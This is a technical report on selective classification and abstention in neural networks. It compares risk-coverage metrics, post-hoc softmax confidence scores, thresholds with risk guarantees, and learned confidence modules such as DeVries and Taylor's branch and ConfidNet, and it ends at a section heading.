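# Learned failure-prediction modules and post-hoc confidence for deciding when a neural network should abstain

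## Abstention, confidence scores and how they are measured

In selective classification, a machine-learning classifier can decline some of its inputs. A model that reads medical scans, for instance, might label the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to a doctor. C. K. Chow studied the idea for character-recognition machines in 1957, and engineers still use the term "reject option". A declined input goes to a person, to another system or to no one. When a specific second model or expert answers instead, this is usually called deferral.

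To abstain sensibly, a system needs a number for each input that tends to be high when the prediction is right and low when it is wrong. One common way to get this number is to train an extra component to produce it, such as a new branch, a new output or a second network, as DeVries and Taylor did in 2018 and Corbière and colleagues did in 2019. In this report, "learned confidence module" means any such addition. The other common way is to compute the number from the trained classifier's existing outputs, which takes almost no extra computation. Both kinds of number serve the same purpose, so the same measurements apply to them.

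### A classifier, a score and a threshold

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) divide a selective classifier into three parts: a classifier $h$ that predicts a label, a function $g$ that gives each input a confidence score, and a threshold $t$. The system outputs $h(x)$ when $g(x) \ge t$ and abstains otherwise.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs, so at full coverage it equals the classifier's ordinary error rate. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows this curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs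 in 100 classes. The network was wrong about 29% of the time when it answered every input, and about 6% of the time when it answered only the half it was more confident about.

A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, with errors at ranks 7 and 10.

| Answer down to rank | 1 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction at that rank | correct | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
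| Coverage | 10% to 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.200 |

Selective risk is zero up to 60% coverage and rises with the error at rank 7. It then falls twice, because the next two answers are correct and increase the number of accepted answers without adding errors. At full coverage it is 20%.

A risk-coverage curve is usually summarised by the area under it (AURC), which Geifman and colleagues proposed as the average of the selective risk over all thresholds. Lower is better. In this example, the AURC is (0.143 + 0.125 + 0.111 + 0.200) / 10, or about 0.058. Because the classifier makes two errors, even a perfect ranking, which would place them at ranks 9 and 10, would have an AURC of 0.031. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to get the "excess AURC", here 0.027, and other authors rescale the excess into a normalised AURC.

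Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on how the scores order the predictions, not on the classifier's accuracy. For example, eight correct and two wrong predictions make 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. If the errors rank 7th and 10th by confidence, six correct predictions score above the first error and all eight score above the second, so the failure AUROC is (6 + 8)/16 = 0.875. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

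### Where the two measures part ways

Failure AUROC does not measure how accurate a classifier is, so a model with 99% accuracy can have the same value as one with 60%, even though a user who cares about total errors would prefer the first. AURC does depend on accuracy, which is a large part of its appeal. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, describe it as the foremost metric in the field.

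AURC awkwardly gives much more weight to errors ranked as more confident. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites AURC as a weighted sum over the errors. With $N$ predictions, an error at rank $r$ adds $(1/r + 1/(r+1) + \dots + 1/N)/N$. In the toy case, the error at rank 7 adds 0.048 and the one at rank 10 adds 0.010. An error at rank 1 would add 0.293, more than six times as much as the one at rank 7.

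Two other orderings of the same ten predictions both have a failure AUROC of 0.5 but differ in AURC. The AURC is 0.303 when the errors are at ranks 1 and 10, and 0.149 when they are at ranks 5 and 6. Nearly all of that gap comes from the error at rank 1.

Heavy weight on the most confident predictions may suit a user for whom one confident mistake would be a disaster, but Traub and colleagues think it excessive for benchmarking. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, they found two methods where AURC gave the better score to the one with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. A handful of very confident errors caused the reversal, and those images turned out to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC was partly measuring noise in the test labels.

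Their replacement, AUGRC, averages the share of all inputs that the system both answers and gets wrong. It depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

This gives 0.04 for the original toy ranking and 0.10 for each of the reshuffled ones. When Traub and colleagues re-ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets, so a claim that one score beats another can depend on the metric. But *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC and failure AUROC must put two scores on the same classifier in the same order, because accuracy is then fixed.

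AURC figures can safely be compared within one paper, but comparing them across papers also needs some care because the calculation and scale can differ. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) computes the area with the trapezoidal rule and divides by the width of the coverage range, whereas Traub and colleagues report plain values multiplied by 1,000.

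### Scores from the outputs a classifier already has

A neural classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\sigma_k(z) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class $\hat{y}$ is the one with the largest logit. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) collects six confidence scores that can be computed from the logits alone. The last two columns of the table below give each score for two invented inputs to a three-class classifier, A with logits (3, 1, 0) and B with logits (6, 5, 0).

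| Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | $\sigma_{\hat{y}}(z)$ | 0.844 | 0.730 |
| Softmax margin | $\sigma_{\hat{y}}(z) - \max_{k \ne \hat{y}} \sigma_k(z)$ | 0.730 | 0.461 |
| Maximum logit | $z_{\hat{y}}$ | 3 | 6 |
| Logit margin | $z_{\hat{y}} - \max_{k \ne \hat{y}} z_k$ | 2 | 1 |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k \sigma_k(z) \log \sigma_k(z)$ | −0.524 | −0.594 |
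| Negative Gini index | $-1 + \sum_k \sigma_k(z)^2$ | −0.273 | −0.395 |

Five of the six scores rank A above B. The maximum logit ranks B above A because it depends only on the top class's logit, which is large for B, even though the logit of B's second class is also large. Adding the same constant to every logit would change the maximum logit but not the other five scores.

MSP, also called softmax response or maximum class probability, is the default baseline nearly everywhere. The other scores often give similar results. With two classes, every score in the table except the maximum logit gives the same ranking. With ten classes, Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, compared MSP and entropy on a small image network and found failure AUROCs of 0.9230 and 0.9233, a difference well within the noise. The choice of formula can matter more with hundreds of classes or when the logits have odd scales,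 which some authors address by normalising the logits first.

### Chow's rule, and the condition attached to it

There is a theoretical reason to start from MSP. Let $P(k \mid x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$, and let every error cost the same (0/1 loss). The chance that the prediction on $x$ is wrong is then

$$r(x) = 1 - P(\hat{y}(x) \mid x)$$

If the system answers a set $A$ of inputs that makes up a share $c$ of all inputs (its coverage), its selective risk is the average of $r$ over $A$. Swapping some inputs in $A$ for an equally likely group outside it with lower $r$ reduces the risk without changing coverage. The risk is therefore lowest when $A$ holds the inputs with the smallest $r$, so the best policy at every coverage answers inputs in descending order of $P(\hat{y}(x) \mid x)$. A softmax classifier predicts the class with the largest softmax value.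 If its softmax values equal the true class probabilities, then $P(\hat{y}(x) \mid x) = \max_k \sigma_k(z)$, which is MSP, and no other score gives a lower selective risk at any coverage.

Chow's original formulation assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and $\varepsilon$ to an abstention. The system should then abstain when $r(x) > \varepsilon$, that is, when MSP falls below $1 - \varepsilon$. These penalties are hard to set when the stakes are a tumour or a car crash, so most recent work fixes a target risk or a target coverage instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on $r(x)$, and that this cut-off is optimal for any fixed classifier, even a bad one. For deferral from one model to another, *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) recovers Chow's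 rule only where the second model is always right.

Real softmax outputs do not equal the true probabilities. Gogulapati's network was overconfident, with a mean MSP of 0.981 on held-out images and an accuracy of 92.4%. Overconfidence alone does little harm to abstention, because any score that puts inputs in the same order as $P(\hat{y}(x) \mid x)$ works as well as the true probability. A network can be overconfident on every input and still rank them well. In Gogulapati's test, ranking the images by entropy put 700 of the 708 errors in the less confident half.

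Errors in confidence scores harm abstention when they are uneven across inputs. Suppose two groups of inputs both get an MSP of 0.9, but the classifier is right on 95% of one group and 70% of the other. No threshold on MSP can separate them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, similarly argues that calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed accuracy, cannot by itself fix a faulty ranking.

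Learned modules and post-hoc formulas both estimate the probability that a particular prediction is correct. The argument for a learned module is that softmax confidence errs in ways that vary from input to input, and that a trained component can learn the pattern, perhaps from the network's internal features. The argument for a formula is that these errors are small, or regular enough to correct by tuning one or two numbers. Franc and colleagues give a way to learn the probability for an arbitrary classifier, by training a regression model to predict the classifier's loss. Theory does not settle which approach will give an estimate closer to the true probability on a given network.

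### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

The literature uses the word "post-hoc" loosely. Borges, Pacheco and Silva (2024), in *Soft Dice Confidence*, call an approach post-hoc if its rejection mechanism is designed or trained after the classifier is trained. Cattelan and Silva count trained networks that take a frozen classifier's features as input among post-hoc methods, although their own study covers only logit formulas. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (2022) and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) both use the word in their titles and train an extra model. The second adds a deferral rule to a fixed classifier.

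In that usage, "post-hoc" refers only to when the work happens, so it doesn't show whether a method involves a new network, which is the distinction at issue here. From here on, "post-hoc confidence" means only a score that a fixed formula computes from the trained classifier's existing outputs, with at most a few tuned numbers. A second network trained on top of a frozen classifier counts as a learned confidence module.

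### Choosing a threshold, with and without a guarantee

Neither kind of score comes with a threshold. The obvious way to choose one is to take labelled examples that the classifier did not train on and pick the lowest threshold at which the error rate among the answered examples meets the target.

A threshold chosen this way can miss its target on new data. Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, tested the method on a system that fetches documents for complicated questions, where a failure is a missing document. Bacellar split 1,000 questions in half at random 2,000 times, chose the threshold on one half and checked it on the other. The threshold missed the target in 56% to 67% of the splits, depending on the target. The rule picks a threshold that met the target on the sample, and some thresholds meet it there only by chance. Selective risk also goes up and down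 as the threshold rises, as the toy example showed, which gives the rule more chances to pick one of these.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). The user supplies a target risk $r^*$, a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and $m$ labelled examples.

1. Sort the examples by confidence score and try the middle one's score as the threshold.
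2. Count the $n$ examples that this threshold would answer, and the $k$ errors among them.
3. Find the upper bound $b$ on the true error rate that solves $\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta / \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold, which answers more; if not, try a higher one. Stop after $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds.

Step 3 divides the permitted failure probability among all the thresholds that the search visits, so with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the labelled examples, the true selective risk is at most $b$ at every one of these thresholds. Geifman and El-Yaniv's version returns the last threshold and its bound, and Bacellar's version returns the lowest threshold that passed.

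SGR's guarantee holds even when the confidence score is poor, so it applies to both MSP and a learned module. A poor score only reduces coverage. The guarantee does require new inputs to come from the same source as the labelled ones. The score must also be fixed before the threshold is chosen, so a module trained on held-out data strictly needs a second held-out set for its threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of 2% for MSP on a standard network, using about 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and $\delta = 0.001$. The resulting system answered 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much harder set with 1,000 classes, a stronger network with a 5% target answered 48.8% of images and got 4.7% of those wrong.

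Guaranteeing a risk level requires many labelled examples. Under the CIFAR-10 settings, certifying a 1% risk would take at least 943 answered examples, even if all of them were correct. Bacellar had about 500 questions per half and a more relaxed $\delta$ of 0.10. SGR then missed its target in only 4% to 7% of splits, but for a 30% target it answered 64% of questions where the naive rule answered 80%, and for a 20% target it could not certify any threshold in 60% of splits. Gogulapati used a related but somewhat more conservative bound with a 5% target. Certified coverage using entropy was 70.8% with 250 labelled images, 80.6% with 500 and 84.8% with 1,000. With 250 images, no coverage could be certified using a fitted combination of MSP, entropy and a feature-distance signal. These results come from one network and one training run, but the mechanism is general. A worse ranking lets more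 errors into the answered set, and each error raises the bound.

Newer rules give weaker guarantees than SGR. The guarantee in *LEC* (2025) holds on average over possible calibration sets, whereas SGR's holds for the great majority of individual sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) returns to the simple rule of choosing the lowest threshold that meets the target, and derives an accuracy bound from how stable that choice is.

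### Four costs

A better ranking has a price, and it comes in four forms.

Retraining the classifier is often the most demanding requirement of an abstention method. Cattelan and Silva call it a significant practical drawback, and it may be impossible for someone who downloaded the model or rents access to it. Retraining also makes experiments harder to interpret. Borges and colleagues note that when the classifier and rejection rule are trained together, a gain may come entirely from a better classifier.

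Every confidence score needs some held-out labels to set its threshold. A learned module may need many more, because a classifier that has overfitted its training set makes few errors there for the module to learn from, and its outputs on those examples differ from its outputs on new ones.

Added parameters, which range from a handful of weights to a network as large as the original, take extra memory and training time.

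Finally, confidence scores differ in how much computation they add per input. In Gogulapati's setup, a forward pass took 0.268 milliseconds per image and computing a combined score took 0.008 milliseconds. Monte Carlo dropout takes far more computation because it runs each input through part of the network many times with random units switched off, then uses the spread of the answers as a measure of doubt. More computation does not guarantee a better score. When Geifman and El-Yaniv compared maximum softmax probability (MSP) with Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate on accepted inputs was about 10% for MSP and more than 20% for dropout.

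Maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no retraining, no extra parameters and almost no extra computation, and it needs labels only to set the threshold. A learned module therefore has to predict failures better than MSP to justify its added requirements.

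## DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, trained with the classifier

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) introduced a small confidence output that trains alongside the class outputs. It was one of the early learned alternatives to maximum softmax probability (MSP). Their main goal was to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a source unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a bedroom given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles.

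Training a confidence output directly is awkward because training images are labeled with their class, but not with how confident a network should be about them. DeVries and Taylor therefore designed a training loss that is lower when the confidence output is low on images the classifier gets wrong.

### Hints at a price

The confidence branch and the layer that computes the logits take the same input, the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. The branch passes these features through one or more further layers to produce a single number, which a sigmoid function maps to a confidence score $c$ between 0 and 1.

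DeVries and Taylor compare training to a test in which a student may ask for hints, at a small penalty for each. A sensible student asks for hints only on the hard questions, so a marker could judge the student's confidence on each question from the hints used. For the network, a hint is a share of the correct answer.

1. The network computes its class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and its confidence $c$.
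2. The training code mixes the probabilities with the correct answer, $p'_i = c \, p_i + (1 - c)\, y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class.
3. The task loss is $-\log p'$ for the correct class, the usual classification loss applied to the mixed probabilities.
4. A penalty of $-\lambda \log c$ joins the task loss. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of hints.

At $c = 1$ there is no hint and no penalty, so the loss is the same as an ordinary classifier's. As $c$ approaches 0, the hint approaches the full correct label, but the penalty grows without limit. After training there are no labels to mix in, so the class output works as in any other classifier, and $c$ serves as the confidence score.

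Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the network gives the correct class a probability of only 0.1. With no hint, the loss is 2.30. With an almost complete hint, at $c = 0.01$, the task loss is close to zero, but the penalty brings the total to 2.31. At $c = 0.37$, the total is 0.90. If the network instead gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss without a hint is 0.11, and any hint would raise it.

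### What the loss asks the branch to learn

DeVries and Taylor describe what happens at the two extremes of $c$, and a little calculus gives the best value in between. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class, known as the true-class probability (TCP). For one image with $p$ held fixed, the loss is

$$L(c) = -\log\bigl(1 - c(1-p)\bigr) - \lambda \log c$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\frac{1-p}{1 - c(1-p)} = \frac{\lambda}{c}$, and therefore

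$$c^* = \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p)}$$

with a cap at 1. The loss is convex in $c$, so this is the only minimum. The table shows the target for three prices.

| True-class probability $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Target reaches 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.91 | $p = 0.91$ |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | $p = 0.67$ |
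| $\lambda = 2$ | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $p = 0.33$ |

The target for $c$ rises with the true-class probability $p$, from $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ at $p = 0$ to 1 at $p = 1/(1+\lambda)$, and stays at 1 for higher $p$. So $c$ is not an estimate of the chance that the prediction is right, although it looks like one. When $p$ is below $1/(1+\lambda)$, the best hint always raises the correct class's mixed probability to exactly that value.

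Saturation does not harm failure prediction when $\lambda$, the weight on the hint penalty, is below 1. The target confidence then reaches 1 only when the true-class probability is above 0.5. A wrong prediction never has a true-class probability that high, because the classifier would have predicted the correct class, so its target stays below 1. At $\lambda = 2$, a wrong prediction with probability 0.4 on the correct class has a target of 1, the same as a perfect prediction.

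This calculation treats each image separately and assumes the branch has access to $p$, but $p$ depends on the label, which the branch never receives. The branch has to output a similar $c$ for images with similar features, whether the classifier is right or wrong, so the best $c$ minimises the average loss over those images.

This averaging could give a learned module an advantage over MSP. In the earlier example, two groups of inputs have the same MSP of 0.9 but accuracies of 95% and 70%. If there are only two classes, the correct class gets 0.9 when the classifier is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the average loss is lowest at $c \approx 0.99$ for the first group and $c \approx 0.67$ for the second, so a threshold on $c$ could separate them. This works only if the features at least partly indicate which group an image belongs to and the training set contains enough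 errors for the branch to learn the difference.

### Three repairs

The plain version of the method did not work reliably, and DeVries and Taylor needed three changes.

During training, $c$ often converged to 1 for every image, which made it useless for ranking. This follows from the formula for $c^*$, because with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, every target equals 1 once the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.67 on every training image. DeVries and Taylor therefore let $\lambda$ vary and fixed a budget $\beta$ for the average of $-\log c$. After each weight update, the training code raises $\lambda$ if this average is above $\beta$ and lowers it if it is below.

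They used $\beta = 0.3$ in all their experiments and found that varying it between 0.1 and 1.0 made little difference to detecting out-of-distribution images. A budget of 0.3 roughly allows $c = 0.05$ on one image in ten and $c = 1$ on the rest. An open-source version of the loss, Nielsen's *Source code for neodroidvision.classification.loss_functions.confidence_loss*, starts $\lambda$ at 0.1 and changes it by only about 1% per update, so $\lambda$ needs about 160 updates in the same direction to reach 0.5.

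In a toy experiment, DeVries and Taylor trained a small network on 500 points in a plane, in two classes that no straight line separates, and added increasing amounts of noise. The branch gave low confidence where the classes overlapped and high confidence elsewhere. With the budget fixed, the lowest confidence values rose as the noise increased. This fits the formula, since more errors under the same budget raise $\lambda$ and therefore the floor $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. DeVries and Taylor suggest a larger budget for noisy data.

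The second problem was that hints harmed the classifier. A hint lowers the loss on a hard image, but it also shrinks the gradient that trains the network to classify that image. In the example with $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.37$, the gradient on the class output is one eighteenth of its normal size. DeVries and Taylor saw networks rely on hints instead of learning complicated class boundaries. They fixed this by giving hints on only half of each batch, so that hard images in the other half train the class output with the full gradient.

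The third problem is harder to fix. Once the classifier has memorised the training set, it makes no errors there for the confidence branch to learn from. DeVries and Taylor found that the branch then began to give low confidence to images that should have been easy.

The budget probably makes this worse, because $\lambda$ keeps falling until the average penalty reaches $\beta$, whether or not any errors remain. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every training image. To reach a budget of 0.3, $\lambda$ has to fall to about 0.0075, which makes the target for these images 0.74. At the same $\lambda$, an image with a probability of 0.98 on the correct class would have a target of 0.37. The branch would then be fitting differences of 0.01 in probability between images that are all easy for the classifier, and these differences may have little to do with which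 new images it will get wrong.

DeVries and Taylor's remedy was to make the training images harder by cropping and flipping them at random and applying Cutout, their earlier technique of masking random regions of an image. They also suggest stopping training early. The branch then learns mostly from errors on distorted training images, and these errors may not resemble those the classifier makes in use.

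### The 2018 results on out-of-distribution images

DeVries and Taylor trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house-number digits. They used three architectures, DenseNet, WideResNet and VGG13, and trained each one five times with the branch and five times without it. They used the networks without the branch to compute the scores for MSP and for ODIN, a stronger method by Liang and colleagues.

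The out-of-distribution images came from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, which are collections of objects and scenes. The most demanding test pooled all 48,925 images, so one threshold had to work for every source. The main measure was the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which is the share of out-of-distribution images a network accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the test images from its own dataset.

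ODIN divides the logits by a large constant (1,000 in this comparison) before the softmax. It also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence. This shift tends to raise confidence more for images from the training distribution, which widens the gap between them and other images. ODIN adds no network, but it needs a gradient calculation and a second pass for each image. For a fair comparison, DeVries and Taylor also shifted the pixels when testing the confidence branch, in the direction that raises $c$.

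The table gives the false positive rates (in per cent) on the pooled images and the networks' classification error without and with the branch.

| Dataset and network | MSP | Branch | ODIN | Branch with pixel shift | Classification error, without / with branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, DenseNet | 12.2 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 2.89 / 2.77 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 15.7 | 5.3 | 13.4 | 5.2 | 2.77 / 2.66 |
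| SVHN, VGG13 | 14.2 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 3.05 / 2.98 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 40.9 | 28.9 | 7.8 | 16.2 | 4.17 / 4.39 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 36.1 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 18.9 | 3.25 / 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 41.6 | 19.2 | 20.2 | 11.2 | 5.28 / 5.44 |

The branch beat MSP in all six rows. Its largest gain in percentage points was with VGG13 on CIFAR-10, where the false positive rate fell from 41.6% to 19.2%. The branch did less well against ODIN, which had a clearly lower rate with DenseNet on CIFAR-10 (7.8% against 16.2%). Adding the branch barely changed classification error, which fell slightly on SVHN and rose slightly on CIFAR-10.

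For the pixel-shift columns, DeVries and Taylor chose the size of the shift using 1,000 held-out images from each out-of-distribution source. Both ODIN and the shifted branch were therefore tuned using the kind of image they were supposed to detect, and a deployed system would not normally have such images available for tuning.

The pooled set contains only real photographs, but DeVries and Taylor also tested images of pure random noise. On these, the branch did much worse than MSP with VGG13 trained on CIFAR-10, the network that gave the branch its best headline result. The false positive rate on uniform noise was 20.7% for MSP and 65.7% for the branch, and on Gaussian noise it was 31.1% and 84.1%. With the other two architectures, the branch did better than MSP on both kinds of noise.

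Such swings are not so surprising, because the loss only ever sees training images. It puts no direct constraint on $c$ for anything else, so a low score on a bedroom or on noise is a by-product of what the branch learned about hard animals and vehicles. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added the missing constraint by fine-tuning the branch to give low scores to a large, varied set of unrelated images. The improvement was large. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the false alarm rate on new kinds of outlier dropped from 38.7% to 20.8%. (Their false alarm rate is the share of ordinary images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers, so it doesn't compare directly with the 2018 figures.)

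### How much of the gain belongs to the branch?

The MSP figures in the 2018 table come from networks trained without the confidence branch, so the comparison mixes two possible effects. $c$ may be a better score than MSP, and training with hints may change the underlying network.

Hendrycks and colleagues separated the two by training new WideResNet classifiers with DeVries and Taylor's published code and taking both scores from the resulting networks. The branch had a lower false alarm rate than MSP on CIFAR-10 (38.7% against 49.3%) and CIFAR-100 (47.9% against 55.6%), but a slightly higher one on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes (66.9% against 64.3%). So $c$ carries information beyond MSP on the two CIFAR datasets, though the gaps are smaller than most of those in the 2018 table.

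The same paper also reports MSP results for ordinarily trained WideResNets. On CIFAR-10, their false alarm rate was 34.9%, lower than with either score from the networks with a branch. On CIFAR-100, it was 62.7%, higher than with either score. The two sets of networks may differ in more than the branch, so the CIFAR-10 result only hints that the training method can sometimes raise the false alarm rate by more than the branch's score lowers it.

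There is less reason to doubt the original measurements. For *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) retrained the branch on CIFAR-10 with a different learning-rate schedule. Their results matched or beat their rerun of the original schedule on every out-of-distribution set except TinyImageNet, where the AUROC was 0.965 and the published figure was 0.970.

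### Foreign images are not the classifier's own errors

The figures in the 2018 table all measure how well a score separates images of one dataset from images of another. None measures failure prediction, which is the ability to rank a classifier's wrong predictions below its right ones. A system that must decide when to abstain needs both abilities, and a score can have only one of them.

The test can even penalise good failure prediction. VGG13 with the branch misclassifies 5.44% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and these are treated as images to accept when the false positive rate is calculated. A score is therefore penalised for ranking a misclassified cat below an out-of-distribution bedroom, although abstaining on the cat would be right. Jaeger and colleagues make this objection to the whole field of out-of-distribution detection, and name DeVries and Taylor among those who say they aim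 to catch a classifier's failures but test something else.

The branch did poorly in later tests of detecting the classifier's own errors. Jaeger and colleagues tried it on six datasets, and it beat MSP on the ordinary test images of only one. It is now used mostly as a comparison method. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), for example, still train networks with its loss in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

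### Misclassified images as a guide to the threshold

The 2018 paper uses the classifier's own errors only to choose the threshold. Someone who deploys an out-of-distribution detector rarely has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive, so DeVries and Taylor proposed using misclassified images from a held-out set instead. Their method splits the held-out images into correctly and incorrectly classified groups, finds the threshold on $c$ that best separates the two, and applies that threshold to new inputs.

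They judged the result by detection error, the average of the share of ordinary images that the detector rejects and the share of out-of-distribution images that it accepts. The table compares the two ways of choosing the threshold, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the pooled photographs. All values are percentages.

| Network | Branch, true outliers | Branch, misclassified images | MSP, true outliers | MSP, misclassified images |
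|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 10.9 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| WideResNet | 9.7 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| VGG13 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 12.3 |

Setting the threshold with misclassified images instead of out-of-distribution examples raised the branch's detection error by 0.9 to 1.8 points. MSP's error rose by at most 0.6 points, and with DenseNet it became lower than the branch's. The increase in the branch's error seems acceptable, since this method doesn't require collecting out-of-distribution examples. Misclassified images gave a higher threshold in every test, so the detector tended to reject too many inputs.

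The idea works because $c$ behaves similarly on out-of-distribution and misclassified images. DeVries and Taylor plotted detection error against the threshold for each kind, and the curves had similar shapes. This plot is the paper's most direct evidence that $c$ responds to the classifier's own errors, but it has no curve for MSP, so it cannot show which score predicts errors better.

Setting a threshold is difficult in practice because accurate classifiers make few errors. At VGG13's error rate, 1,000 held-out images would contain only about 54. DeVries and Taylor warn that small changes in the threshold can sometimes greatly affect a detector's quality.

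### What the branch costs

The branch adds few parameters. In its smallest form, as in Nielsen's code, it is one extra output next to the class logits. It also adds negligible computation, since the same forward pass produces both $c$ and the prediction. Only the optional pixel shift adds much computation, because it requires a gradient calculation and a second forward pass for each image.

The branch also needs few held-out labels, because it learns from the training set. Held-out images are used only to set the threshold and, if there is a pixel shift, its size.

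The main drawback of this method is that it requires retraining the classifier. DeVries and Taylor trained each network for 200 or 300 epochs, using hints and a $\lambda$ that changed during training from the start. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues published the following year, starts from a trained classifier and trains a second network to predict the true-class probability directly.

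## ConfidNet, a second network that predicts the probability of the true class

The true-class probability (TCP) determined the best hint size in DeVries and Taylor's loss, but they did not train their branch to predict it directly. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) trained a separate network, ConfidNet, to predict the TCP and left the trained classifier unchanged.

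### The argument against the largest probability

Corbière and colleagues object that MSP is the largest softmax output whether or not that class is right, so wrong predictions often get high scores. They plotted MSP for a network's predictions on the CIFAR-10 test images, and the scores of right and wrong predictions overlapped considerably. When they plotted TCP instead, the two groups separated almost completely, because the wrong predictions' scores shifted towards zero.

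This plot is weaker evidence than it looks. On a correct prediction, TCP and MSP are equal, because the predicted class is the true class. They differ only on errors, where computing TCP requires the label. The clean separation therefore shows what is possible with the label, which is unavailable when the model is in use. In practice, the method depends on how well a network can estimate TCP from the image alone.

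Corbière and colleagues also criticise entropy. Suppose a network outputs the probabilities (0.65, 0.35) for one image and (0.35, 0.65) for another, with the true class listed first in both. The first prediction is right and the second is wrong, but they have the same entropy. They also have the same MSP, so the example counts against both scores. Only other information about the images could distinguish the two predictions.

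### Two guarantees and the gap between them

TCP has two properties that MSP lacks. Let $p$ be the TCP of an image and $K$ the number of classes.

- **If $p > 1/2$, the prediction is right.** The other classes share less than 1/2 between them, so each has a smaller probability than the true class. The classifier therefore predicts the true class.
- **If $p < 1/K$, the prediction is wrong.** Suppose it were right. Then $p$ would be the largest of the $K$ probabilities, and their sum would be at most $Kp$, which is less than 1. But softmax probabilities sum to exactly 1, so the prediction cannot be right.

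When the true class's probability is between $1/K$ and $1/2$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.4, the prediction is right when two other classes have 0.3 each and wrong when a single other class has 0.6. This range is the single point 1/2 for two classes, but it runs from 0.001 to 0.5 for 1,000 classes.

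Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice on CIFAR-10. They suggest that overconfidence may explain this, since a network that puts nearly all its probability on one class rarely gives the true class an intermediate probability.

They also tried dividing TCP by MSP. This ratio is 1 for every correct prediction and below 1 for every error, so no value is ambiguous. It may be harder to learn, because every correct prediction has the same target.

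Both guarantees apply to TCP itself. ConfidNet only estimates TCP, and an estimate of 0.6 does not guarantee a correct prediction.

### Training in two stages

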